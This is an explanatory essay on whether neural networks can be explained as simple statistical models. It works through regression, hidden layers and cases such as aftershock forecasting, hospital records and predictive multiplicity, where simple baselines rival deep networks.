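# Whether neural networks are explainable as simple statistical models, and why analysing them lags behind building them

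## What it means to call a neural network a simple statistical model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples, such as labelled photographs or long runs of text. The function can then produce outputs for new inputs. Neural networks recognise faces, translate documents and produce the answers of chatbots. A person who looks at the numbers learns almost nothing about how the network arrives at an output.

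People disagree about why neural networks are opaque. Some critics hold that many networks are just overcomplicated versions of regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, and that they stay opaque mainly because few people try to analyse them. Others think that trained networks contain something researchers do not yet know how to interpret. Deciding between these views requires defining "regression", "network" and "simple" carefully.

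### From regression to layers of neurons

Linear regression predicts a quantity ŷ from inputs x₁ to xₚ as a weighted sum plus a constant:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The constant b and the weights w are the model's parameters. Fitting here means choosing the parameter values that minimize the average squared difference between predictions and recorded outcomes. The lecturer in an introductory MIT OpenCourseWare course congratulates students who have run a linear regression on having already done machine learning, and presents neural networks as one of many methods for learning a mapping from example inputs to outputs.

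Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes. It computes the same weighted sum, η, and passes it through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

p = e^η / (1 + e^η), where η = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ

A simple statistical model has few parameters or a standard form, and a person can tell how it behaves from the fitted numbers. Suppose a bank predicts which borrowers will default by fitting η = −2 + 1.5 × (missed payments), where η is the log-odds of default. A borrower with no missed payments has η = −2 and a 12% probability of default. With two missed payments, η is 1 and the probability is 73%. The two parameters describe the whole model, so a loan officer can see from them that each further missed payment adds 1.5 to η, which multiplies the odds of default by about 4.5.

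An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an "activation function". If that function is the S-shaped sigmoid, the neuron has the same formula as logistic regression. The lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon's *Neural Networks* (2022) count logistic regression as a network with two layers, inputs and output, and treat such networks as "a slight variant on linear models". Because the sigmoid always rises, predicting "yes" when the output is above 50% is the same as predicting "yes" when the weighted sum is above a fixed value.

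Larger networks wire many neurons together, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The layers in between are hidden layers. Wiring alone gains nothing if each neuron only takes a weighted sum. Take a first layer that computes

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂

and a second layer that computes

y₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂

Substituting gives y₁ = 5x₁ + 3x₂ and y₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂. Each layer's weights can be written as a table, called a matrix. Applying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), then the one with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), gives the same result as applying the single matrix with rows (5, 3) and (−2, 3). A hundred such layers could also be replaced by one.

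Now suppose a nonlinear step between the layers replaces h₁ or h₂ with zero if it is negative. (Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The input (1, 1) still gives h = (3, 2) and y = (8, 1). The input (−1, −1) gives h = (−3, −2), which becomes (0, 0), so y = (0, 0), the same output as for the input (0, 0). No single matrix can produce these outputs, even with added constants, because a weighted sum that rises by 8 from (0, 0) to (1, 1) must fall by 8 from (0, 0) to (−1, −1).

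*The future of everything is lies*, an essay critical of language models, describes such a model as "a pile of linear algebra applied to an input vector". The essay uses this phrase to explain why the models produce some output for every input, even where they should not, and the phrase is accurate enough for that purpose. Taken literally, though, it would describe a single matrix, because a series of linear operations can be combined into one.

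A staircase lamp shows what the nonlinear step buys. It has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down. No weighted sum can separate "on" from "off" here. The scores for the two "on" positions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for the two "off" positions, so the "on" scores cannot both be the higher ones. Two hidden neurons are enough to fix this:

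h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), lamp = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the switch positions (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. The last step is an ordinary linear regression with h₁ and h₂ as inputs rather than the switch positions.

On this picture, hidden layers compute new inputs for a final regression, and fitting the network determines what those inputs should be. The notes from Carnegie Mellon call the picture "basically right" but warn against reading meaning into single hidden neurons. A neuron has its effect only together with the rest of its layer, so whatever the layer represents may be spread over all its neurons. The notes cite an experiment on image classifiers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. The images that most strongly activated a single neuron looked coherent, which made it easy to invent a story about what the neuron detects,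 but the images that most strongly activated random mixtures of neurons also looked coherent. People are good at inventing such stories. In another study cited in the notes, undergraduates readily made up stories that connected long lists of random dictionary words.

Engineers fit networks by gradient descent, which doesn't require anyone to know what h₁ or h₂ stands for. The computer starts with initial weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error, and works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. For a weight in the last layer of a regression network, the error's rate of change is proportional to the product of the prediction error, the slope of the activation function, and the value arriving along that connection. For earlier layers, the computer passes the errors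 backwards through the connecting weights, a method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams named back-propagation in 1986.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is a bigger arrangement of similar parts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Most current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list through many layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average numbers drawn from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's list. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately, with a hidden layer much like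 the lamp's. At the end, the model in effect runs a logistic regression on the last list of numbers, with one class for every token in its vocabulary.

### The statisticians' reply

When neural networks first became popular, many statisticians were unimpressed. They said a network was a nonlinear regression, one more generalisation of the linear model among the many they already had.

Bob Carpenter gives a friendlier version of the same idea in *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Generalised linear models include linear and logistic regression. In these models, a weighted sum of the inputs goes into a formula for the distribution of the outcome. Carpenter replaces only the weighted sum with a neural network. He argues that the two are "just different functions mapping the covariates [inputs] to expected values". Gelman had hired him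 in 2010 to work on regressions with interactions, terms that let the effect of one input depend on another, and wanted a system that would add them automatically. That was a "combinatorial nightmare" even with a handful of inputs, whereas a large network learns the interactions during fitting. In the comments, Gelman agreed with the general point and classed such networks as regularised regression, meaning regression with a constraint that limits overfitting.

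All this is right about the form of a network, but it implies very little about simplicity, because the family of models is close to unlimited. With enough hidden neurons, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any smooth function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Adding that one layer takes the models from "basically linear" to "basically anything", in the words of Carnegie Mellon's notes. Polynomials can approximate these functions just as closely.

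The modeller also loses readable coefficients in the swap. In a generalised linear model, a coefficient is the rate at which the weighted sum changes when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Carpenter concedes that a network's parameters "don't have natural interpretations". One commenter thought the loss smaller than it sounds, because they had already given up on reading coefficients in regressions with two-way interactions and plotted predictions for chosen cases instead. Others were more critical. Large networks usually have more parameters than the data can determine, so many different settings fit about equally well, and one reader who refitted even simple networks a few times got "wildly different results". Carpenter answered that he was glossing over "a world of differences" to bring out a similarity in structure. That is a fair defence of the post, but if two fits of the same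 design to the same dataset can differ so much, naming the family they belong to cannot explain what either of them does.

### Chapman's argument about run-time understanding

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman, who holds a PhD in artificial intelligence, focuses on the particular trained network. The book's companion, *Gradient Dissent*, is a technical critique of current AI methods. Chapman calls neural networks "backprop networks", after the method used to fit them, and uses "backpropaganda" for misleading ways of talking about them. Chapman thinks such talk helps to justify building systems by trial and error without guiding principles.

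In his view, the understanding that matters most for safety is "run-time, task-relevant, and algorithmic" (Fluidity, *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead*, 2024, a podcast episode that reads the work aloud). Run-time understanding concerns what a finished network does with an input, not how fitting changed its weights. To be task-relevant and algorithmic, it must also describe the network's steps in terms of the task. For the lamp network, such a description is short: h₁ counts the switches that are up, h₂ is 1 only when both are up, and the output subtracts 2 in that case. Neither a chart of how the error fell during fitting nor a printout of the weights would provide this description.

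Chapman holds that AI research has neglected this and that little such understanding exists. Researchers have concentrated instead on "black box investigation of training time phenomena", according to Fluidity's *Do AI As Science Instead* (2024). He grants that the best of that work is scientifically excellent but objects that its hypotheses are mostly irrelevant to users and society. He was blunter in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, a 2017 essay on his site Meaningness, where he complained that papers commonly report that some type of network got some percentage right on some task without offering a hypothesis, even though experiments in the field are perfectly repeatable.

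His evidence that the missing understanding is within reach comes from image classifiers. According to the summary from Fluidity's *Classifying Images* (2025), they get their power from checking in parallel for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns", such as local patches of texture. The summary limits this claim to "these systems, at least", so language models would need separate evidence. It also describes only the individual patterns as simple, and a classifier that checks for a vast number of them is far more complex than the bank's two-parameter model. The episode's reading list includes many studies in which other researchers probed what trained classifiers respond to, so "neglected" must mean that such work is scarce compared with the work of building networks, which is a weaker but believable claim.

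In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject talk of black boxes. They argue that people know these systems' mechanistic structure and purpose because people designed and built them. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the readable code engineers write only adjusts trillions of numbers, and that this code is not the AI itself.

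The lamp network suggests that both sides are partly right. If its last weight is changed from −2 to −1, the lamp is on whenever at least one switch is up. The design stays the same, and everything Guest and colleagues count as known about the structure still holds. The rule the network follows depends on a number that, in a real network, no designer picked. Anyone can trace that number's effect by hand when there are only a few others. Chapman's optimism depends on something comparable being possible at a much larger scale.

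### Three claims that sound alike

"It's just a regression" can mean at least three things.

- **Equal-prediction claim:** a simple model reaches the same accuracy on the task as the network.
- **Same-function claim:** a simple model gives nearly the same output as the trained network on each input.
- **Same-mechanism claim:** the steps the network carries out internally are those of a simple model.

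The claims get stronger down the list, and each implies the ones above it. A network that goes through the steps of a simple model also produces that model's outputs, and two models with the same outputs have the same accuracy. As the lamp example shows, a weaker claim does not imply the stronger ones.

With its last weight set to −1, the network predicts "on" whenever at least one switch is up. If all four positions are equally common, it is right three times out of four and wrong when both switches are up. A logistic regression with η = 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ predicts "on" unless both switches are up. It is also right three times out of four, but it is wrong when both are down. The two models have the same accuracy but give opposite answers in two of the four positions, so they satisfy the equal-prediction claim but not the same-function claim.

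With the weight restored to −2, the network can be compared with a linear regression that has an interaction term, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Both give 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the same-function claim holds for every position the switches can take. The same-mechanism claim fails, because the regression multiplies the two inputs together and the network doesn't. Models that agree on every familiar input can still differ on unfamiliar ones. If someone replaced the switches with dimmers and set both to halfway, the network would output 1 and the regression 0.5.

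Cognitive scientists face a similar problem. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how they reason from a model's performance on a task to the algorithm it runs, and from there to the human mind.

Much of the folklore about neural networks concerns only their performance. *When DOES it make sense to use AI?* (2026) quotes from memory a line in an early textbook, tentatively attributed to John S. Denker, that "Neural networks are the second-best way to do almost anything." The advice is to avoid a network when the right rules or the right statistical analysis is known, and the article gives a first-hand account of replacing a home-made handwriting network with a hand-tailored system. At most, this supports the claim that a simple model can predict as well as a network, and only for tasks that people already know how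 to do well.

To test that claim, a researcher needs a baseline, which is a simpler method run on the same data and scored in the same way. To test the same-function claim, the researcher must compare outputs for each input, preferably including inputs unlike the training data. Chapman's account of image classifiers is about mechanism, so testing it requires looking inside the network and changing parts of it to see what happens.

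## When a simple model predicts as well as a deep network

The claim that a simple model predicts as well as a deep network is the easiest to test, because it only requires a simple baseline to compare with the network. Researchers have made this comparison on data about earthquakes, hospital patients, living cells and product recommendations, and the simple models have often done about as well as the networks.

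### Forecasting aftershocks with one neuron

Large earthquakes trigger smaller ones called aftershocks. Seismologists have good rules for how strong the largest aftershock will be and how quickly the activity dies down, but they find it harder to forecast where aftershocks will strike. Their usual method, the Coulomb failure stress change, estimates how far an earthquake has pushed the nearby rock towards slipping. To use it, they have to assume which way the faults in that rock run.

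In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues published *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* in *Nature*. They used 199 reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 large earthquakes, and divided the rock around each fault into cubes 5 km across. For each cube, they calculated the six numbers that describe how the earthquake changed the stress there, and checked whether any aftershock struck it in the following year. They trained a network on about three-quarters of the earthquakes to predict from these numbers whether a cube would have an aftershock, and tested it on the rest.

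The network has 12 inputs: the sizes of the six stress numbers, and the same six values with a minus sign. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons follow, and then a single sigmoid neuron that gives the probability of an aftershock. Each neuron has one weight per input plus a constant, so the parameters add up like this:

- first hidden layer: 50 × (12 + 1) = 650
- five more hidden layers: 5 × 50 × (50 + 1) = 12,750
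- output neuron: 50 + 1 = 51

The total is 13,451. The inputs with minus signs add no information. A neuron that multiplies x by u and −x by v gets (u − v)x, which it could get from x alone with a weight of u − v, so 300 of the weights are redundant.

The team scored the network by the area under a curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes that a model correctly flags against the share of quiet cubes that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score for predicting aftershocks is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random cube with aftershocks higher than a random cube without them. Suppose two cubes with aftershocks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three quiet cubes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The aftershock cube scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

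The network's AUC was 0.849, against 0.583 for the Coulomb method. *Nature*'s news section overstated this result in its headline, "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". Only 6% of the cubes to which the network gave a probability above 50% had aftershocks, compared with 3% for the Coulomb method.

The following April, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), two researchers in Zurich, responded with *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. *Nature* carried their comment that October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. They reran the network and then replaced it with a logistic regression that has a single input, x, such as the sum of the sizes of the six stress numbers:

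η = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x

Here η is again the log-odds, and the model has two parameters. Its AUC was 0.85, the same as the network's. Aftershocks occurred in 5.4% of the cubes it flagged, the same precision as in the rerun of the network.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cubes, and a logistic regression with one input and a positive weight ranks them in the order of that input. Any positive weight would therefore give the same AUC, and so would ranking the cubes by the input without fitting anything. The two parameters are needed only to turn stress into a probability.

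Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress altogether, because nobody measures it directly. Seismologists calculate it from the slip, using assumptions about how stiff the rock is. Their second regression uses the distance r from the fault and the average slip d, both in metres:

η = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

The model has three parameters and an AUC of 0.86, and it is easy to interpret. Because 2.32 is very close to the natural logarithm of 10, and 1.16 is half of that, the odds of an aftershock are roughly proportional to √d / r. Doubling the distance halves the odds, and quadrupling the slip doubles them. With a slip of 1 m, the model gives a cube 1 km from the fault a probability of 96%, one 10 km away 71% and one 100 km away 19%. These figures are far too high for real rock, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. Seismologists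 had long known that aftershocks thin out with distance in about this way.

The deep network's 13,451 parameters added little. A network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, or 421 parameters, also reached 0.85. Mignan (2019) explains in *Forecasting aftershocks* that the deep network received one cube at a time, as a row of 12 numbers in a table, so it could not have found any pattern that stretches across neighbouring cubes. For comparison, a standard exercise in recognising handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and two hidden layers are enough to get about 98% of the digits right. In a survey discussed below, Mignan and Broccardo add that taking the sizes of the stress numbers discards their direction. What remains mostly reflects how far a cube is from the fault and how much the fault slipped.

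The original authors did not accept that they had missed anything. Synced's news article on the dispute, *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, quotes the senior author, Brendan Meade, calling the fact that a simpler model can closely approximate the network "a core result of our paper". Mignan replied that this "dismisses Occam's razor", the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation.

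Meade has a point about what the paper contains. DeVries and colleagues compared the network's forecasts for idealised faults with 40 simpler quantities, and three of these each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecasts. One of their figures gives an AUC of 0.8474 for the largest change in shear stress alone, next to 0.8486 for the network. But the abstract compares the network's accuracy only with that of the Coulomb method, and presents the link to simple quantities as an insight from machine learning. Mignan and Broccardo object that the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 using simple stress measures, without a network. Their objection holds, because anyone with a list of 40 candidates can rank them by AUC directly.

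Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, made a separate complaint after finding that the network scored higher on the test earthquakes than on the training ones. He took this as a sign of data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases had reached the training data. *Nature* declined to issue a correction, and DeVries and Meade replied that they were earthquake scientists looking for insight into aftershocks. The leakage charge matters less than the regression, because the simple model did as well as the network on the same test, flawed or not. The claim that the two predict equally well therefore holds here, though two models with equal AUCs can still disagree about individual cubes.

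### Hospital records and five time buckets

A cube of rock comes with six numbers, whereas a hospital record can contain hundreds of thousands of entries of many kinds, which ought to suit a deep network better. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, tested this in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, using data on 216,221 hospital stays at two American medical centres. They fed in all the data in time order instead of choosing variables, including drug orders, lab results, nurses' charts and, at one of the two centres, the text of doctors' notes. By discharge, the average stay had 216,744 separate items.

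The deep model combined three network designs, and the baselines were logistic regressions built on variables from earlier medical studies. The table gives the AUCs for hospitals A and B.

| Outcome | Deep networks (A / B) | Regression on chosen variables (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.74 |

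The regression for deaths used 28 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and common lab tests. With an alarm set to catch 80% of deaths, staff at hospital A would have had to examine 14.3 patients per death caught with the regression, and 7.4 with the networks. Rajkomar and Oren (2018) reported the same gains over "traditional" methods in *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Google's public summary of the work.

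The paper's supplement contains much stronger baselines, which Tangchitnob (2023) describes in *Journal Club*, a set of slides on the paper. One is a logistic regression on all the available variables, regardless of when the hospital recorded them. Another sorts the variables into five time buckets: within a day, a week, a month or a year, and anything older. Uri Shalit, a professor at the Technion in Israel, pointed out on Twitter that in the supplement's results, regularised logistic regression did almost exactly as well as the deep networks.

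The buckets help because the importance of a reading depends on when it was taken. Low blood pressure an hour ago may mean that a patient is dying, while low blood pressure three years ago probably means very little. A regression that ignores time has to give both readings the same weight. Buckets make them separate inputs, so the regression can give the recent one a large weight and the old one a weight near zero. The networks learned how to use the timing during training, but a person who understood the problem had to build it into the regression's inputs.

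The deep networks saved some labour, which the paper presents as a main advantage. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a common belief that preparing data takes 80% of the effort in this kind of modelling. But choosing five time intervals takes little work compared with picking variables for each new prediction. The networks halved false alarms relative to the 28-measurement regression, and their gain over the stronger regression is probably far smaller.

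However, the regression is simple only in form. Each patient had tens of thousands of possible predictors, and a regression that uses all of them, split by time, needs a huge number of weights. Anyone can say exactly how it turns inputs into a probability, but nobody could take in its weights the way a loan officer takes in the two numbers of the bank's default model.

### Missing and weak baselines

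Surveying a whole field gives a better idea of how often this happens than two famous cases can. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, by Mignan and Broccardo, covers 77 studies that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all of them claimed good results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

Many of the baselines were also easy to beat. Of the studies with a baseline, 22% used randomised data or a Poisson model, which treats earthquakes as independent events with a steady average rate. Real earthquakes cluster, so a model can beat a Poisson baseline just by picking up the clustering. Most of the other studies compared their network with other machine-learning methods, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own.

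Mignan and Broccardo showed how little a good score can mean by building a baseline from the Gutenberg–Richter law, which gives the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m as 10^(a − bm). Because b is usually about 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. The baseline estimates a and b from past earthquakes and extrapolates to large ones. When tested on simulated earthquakes with no warning signs, it still reached an R-score of 0.67, because seismically active regions have more earthquakes of every size. The R-score is the share of events a method catches minus the share of quiet periods in which it raises a false alarm. One widely cited network had a perfect R-score of 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test data contained only two of them. Mignan and Broccardo add that none of this proves the published networks wrong.

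A network can outperform a simple model only because the simple model lacks a small detail. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes a network that forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes in each cell of a map. The network beat a linear baseline that used one constant for the whole map and so had no direct way to express that some places have more earthquakes than others. The network's advantage disappeared when the baseline had a separate constant for each cell.

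*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several other fields in which simple models have outperformed neural networks. In recommendation systems, which suggest products or films, a 2019 review found that simpler rules could often outperform six of the seven neural methods that the reviewers were able to reproduce. On 45 medium-sized datasets in table form, models built from decision trees outperformed neural networks, even after an extensive search for better network settings. In long-range forecasting of time series, one-layer linear models beat transformers across nine datasets. These comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, and newer networks may do better.

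In a more recent example from biology, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep networks that predict how the activity of a cell's genes will change when scientists switch some of them off or on. Five were foundation models, which are large networks first trained on broad collections of data. None of the seven outperformed simple baselines. A simple way to predict the effect of altering two genes is to add up the effects of altering each alone. A network improves on this sum only if it can predict where the two genes interact.

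Researchers are more likely to publish a re-examination when it overturns an earlier result, so these examples exaggerate how often simple models do at least as well as deep networks. A fairer estimate requires studies chosen before anyone knew how the baselines would perform.

### AI-built baselines for 36 published studies

Ellington and colleagues collected 36 prediction tasks from articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each article presented a deep-learning method for a problem in the physical or life sciences. For every task, the AI model Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote a program to make predictions. The program had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors, without any pretrained network. The researchers repeated this five times per task and scored the predictions on data the model had not seen.

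The tasks use different measures of success, so the researchers converted each result into a ratio that they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep network's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a guess made without any real modelling, such as predicting the average every time. For example, in the task of identifying mutations that alter how active a gene is, the trivial AUC is 0.5 and the published network's is 0.8. A baseline with an AUC of 0.74 would beat the trivial score by 0.24, compared with the network's 0.30, so its strength would be 80%. A strength of 100% means that the baseline scores as well as the network.

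The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published network in 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the network's gain in six. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

A baseline at the median strength of 95.5% can be nearly as accurate as the network or much less accurate, depending on the task. For predicting how well substances dissolve, the trivial guess has an error of 1.10 and the network has one of 0.95. A baseline at 95.5% strength would have an error of 0.96, a difference hardly anyone would notice. For the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial error is 11.2 and the network's is 0.254. A baseline of the same strength would have an error of 0.75, almost three times the network's, which would matter to a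 chemist who needs precise energies. Ellington and colleagues warn that equal steps in strength need not be equally useful.

The baselines in this study were not necessarily simple, because the instructions asked only for a reasonable one. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees. This method fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and the result can be about as hard to read as a network. Another 47 programs used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and the AI model was allowed to train small networks of its own. The study therefore supports the claim that a generic model that takes half an hour to run often gets most of the accuracy of a specially designed one, but how often a linear or logistic regression would have done so is unknown.

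The sample is also limited to studies whose authors made their data public, and those authors may be more careful than most or work on problems with tidier data. It contains only tasks with a definite right answer, so it leaves out networks that generate text, images or new molecules. The comparison could be unfair in either direction. The AI model may have had an advantage because the files it could read often included the score to beat. But half an hour without a graphics processor is a tight limit, and on a separate set of nine tasks, five hours of repeated attempts raised the mean strength from 88% to 96%, though with so few tasks that gain could be due to chance.

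Results on the same nine tasks suggest that the accuracy depends much more on the data than on the original paper's ideas. The median strength was 88% when Claude had the paper's full text and 82% when it had none of the text. With a tenth of the training examples, the median fell to 62%, and with none it fell to 17%.

### Where deep networks pull ahead

The six tasks with the weakest baselines all had raw inputs: sequences of DNA or protein, text strings that describe a structure, or the coordinates of atoms. One task was to predict whether two strands of DNA would bind to each other. Random guessing gets 50% of these right, and the published network gets 84%. Another was to predict where in a cell a protein ends up. Both results are uncertain because only two of the five attempts on each task produced a score.

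But raw inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Ellington and colleagues note that other tasks with the same kinds of input, including one on RNA folding, had baselines at or near 100%. In biology, then, simple models match deep networks on some tasks but not others, sometimes with nearly the same type of data.

Images show most clearly why raw inputs can be hard for a regression. Take two neighbouring pixels that are each either bright or dark. An edge runs between them if exactly one is bright. As with the staircase lamp, no weighted sum of the two inputs can detect this. A regression could detect it with an extra input for the pair, but even the tiny pictures in the digit exercise have 784 pixels, which make more than 300,000 pairs, and recognising a digit also requires combinations of more than two pixels. A network with hidden layers can learn which combinations are useful.

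Language has the same problem on a larger scale. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a regression on word counts gives them the same output. Adding inputs for word order would help, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples, most of which never occur in any training text. No known regression on hand-made inputs can hold a conversation or write a working program. Even the baseline study needed a large language model to read the instructions and write the code for the boosted trees.

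Protein structure is the standard example from science. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Two blocks that are far apart in the sequence may touch in the folded protein. Experts had worked for decades without finding a short list of measurements from which a regression could predict the shape. Ellington and colleagues, whose paper is about exaggerated advances in deep learning, still count AlphaFold among the major ones.

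Seismology allows a clear comparison because it uses both tables and raw recordings. Mignan and Broccardo recommend simple models for earthquake catalogues, which are tables of times, places and magnitudes. They recommend deep networks for raw recordings of ground motion. These networks detect earthquakes that older methods miss and can make a catalogue ten times longer. A network can thus turn the recordings into a table, and a regression can then predict well from it.

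When a simple model does well, somebody has usually already done the difficult work of preparing its inputs. In the aftershock study, the inputs were stresses calculated from the slip on a fault, using physicists' theory of how solids deform. In the hospital study, a person chose the time buckets. Bin Yu and collaborators took this approach surprisingly far when they used brain scans to roughly reconstruct the films people were watching. They drew on existing brain science to work out which visual patterns excite which pathways. With those patterns as inputs, they needed only a LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero.

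The amount of data also matters. One team in the earthquake survey turned maps of Taiwan's earthquakes into images with 65,536 pixels, a kind of input that deep networks handle well, but had fewer than 500 images for training. Its network's R-score was only 0.303. Simpler networks in the survey had higher scores, although their test sets were too small for a firm comparison. The aftershock network had more than 131,000 training examples, but they came from fewer than 118 earthquakes, and cubes around the same fault have a lot in common.

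Sometimes no model can do better because the inputs lack the necessary information. Mignan and Broccardo noticed that every aftershock model they tried levelled off at an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86, whether it had three parameters or 13,451. If distance and slip hold nearly all the usable information in the data, extra layers can't improve the predictions much. Better measurements of the rock might make more accurate predictions possible, and a deep network might then outperform a simple model.

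## Whether an equally accurate simple model explains the network

Suppose a bank replaces its neural network with a three-line rule that is right just as often. The rule may not explain how the network worked, because the two could be wrong about different borrowers.

### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Take two models that each predict correctly whether a borrower will default in 90 cases out of 100. They give different answers for a borrower only when exactly one of them is wrong. If they make the same ten mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree about 20 borrowers, and if the mistakes fall independently, about 18. For error rates e₁ and e₂, the general rule is:

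|e₁ − e₂| ≤ share of cases with different answers ≤ e₁ + e₂

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how much similarly accurate models can disagree on real data. They used criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again. A linear classifier 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly tied models one chose. All these models were simple and had the same form, so even a perfectly readable model can be a poor guide to what a similarly accurate one does.

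The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) considers a linear regression that may use only five of 30 available inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest, yet they point to different inputs as important. Breiman also fitted a small neural network to the same data 100 times, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

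He was criticizing statisticians who fit one model and then treat it as a description of how nature produced the data. His warning applies equally to someone who fits a regression to the data and treats it as a description of a network fitted to the same data.

### Models that tie on test data and part on new data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Equal performance on that test data does not show how the models will behave on data from other sources.

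One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics with two parameters. β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.25 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20, so the two versions fit the early weeks equally well. But each early case infects βD other people, which is 2 in the first version and 6 in the second. At the peak, 15% of the population is infected in the first version and 53% in the second.

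Deep networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The copies all labelled about 75.9% of the test photographs correctly, but a typical pair disagreed on 16% of the photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the average pair disagreed on 51%. Copies of a larger and more accurate classifier disagreed on 6% of the test photographs and 25% of ObjectNet. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much as on the clean ones.

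### Fitting a simple model to the network itself

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by fitting the simple model, then called a surrogate model, to the network's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with decision trees, which produce an output by applying a series of tests to the input. Their program, TREPAN, runs the network on chosen inputs, records the outputs and builds a tree that reproduces them. A researcher doesn't have to know the correct outputs for these inputs, so can make up as many inputs as are needed to build the tree.

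The measure of success is fidelity. If f is the network, g is the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ are inputs not used to fit the surrogate, then

fidelity = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Accuracy instead compares g(xᵢ) with the recorded outcome yᵢ. If a network and a tree are both 90% accurate on a yes-or-no task, the tree's fidelity to the network can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

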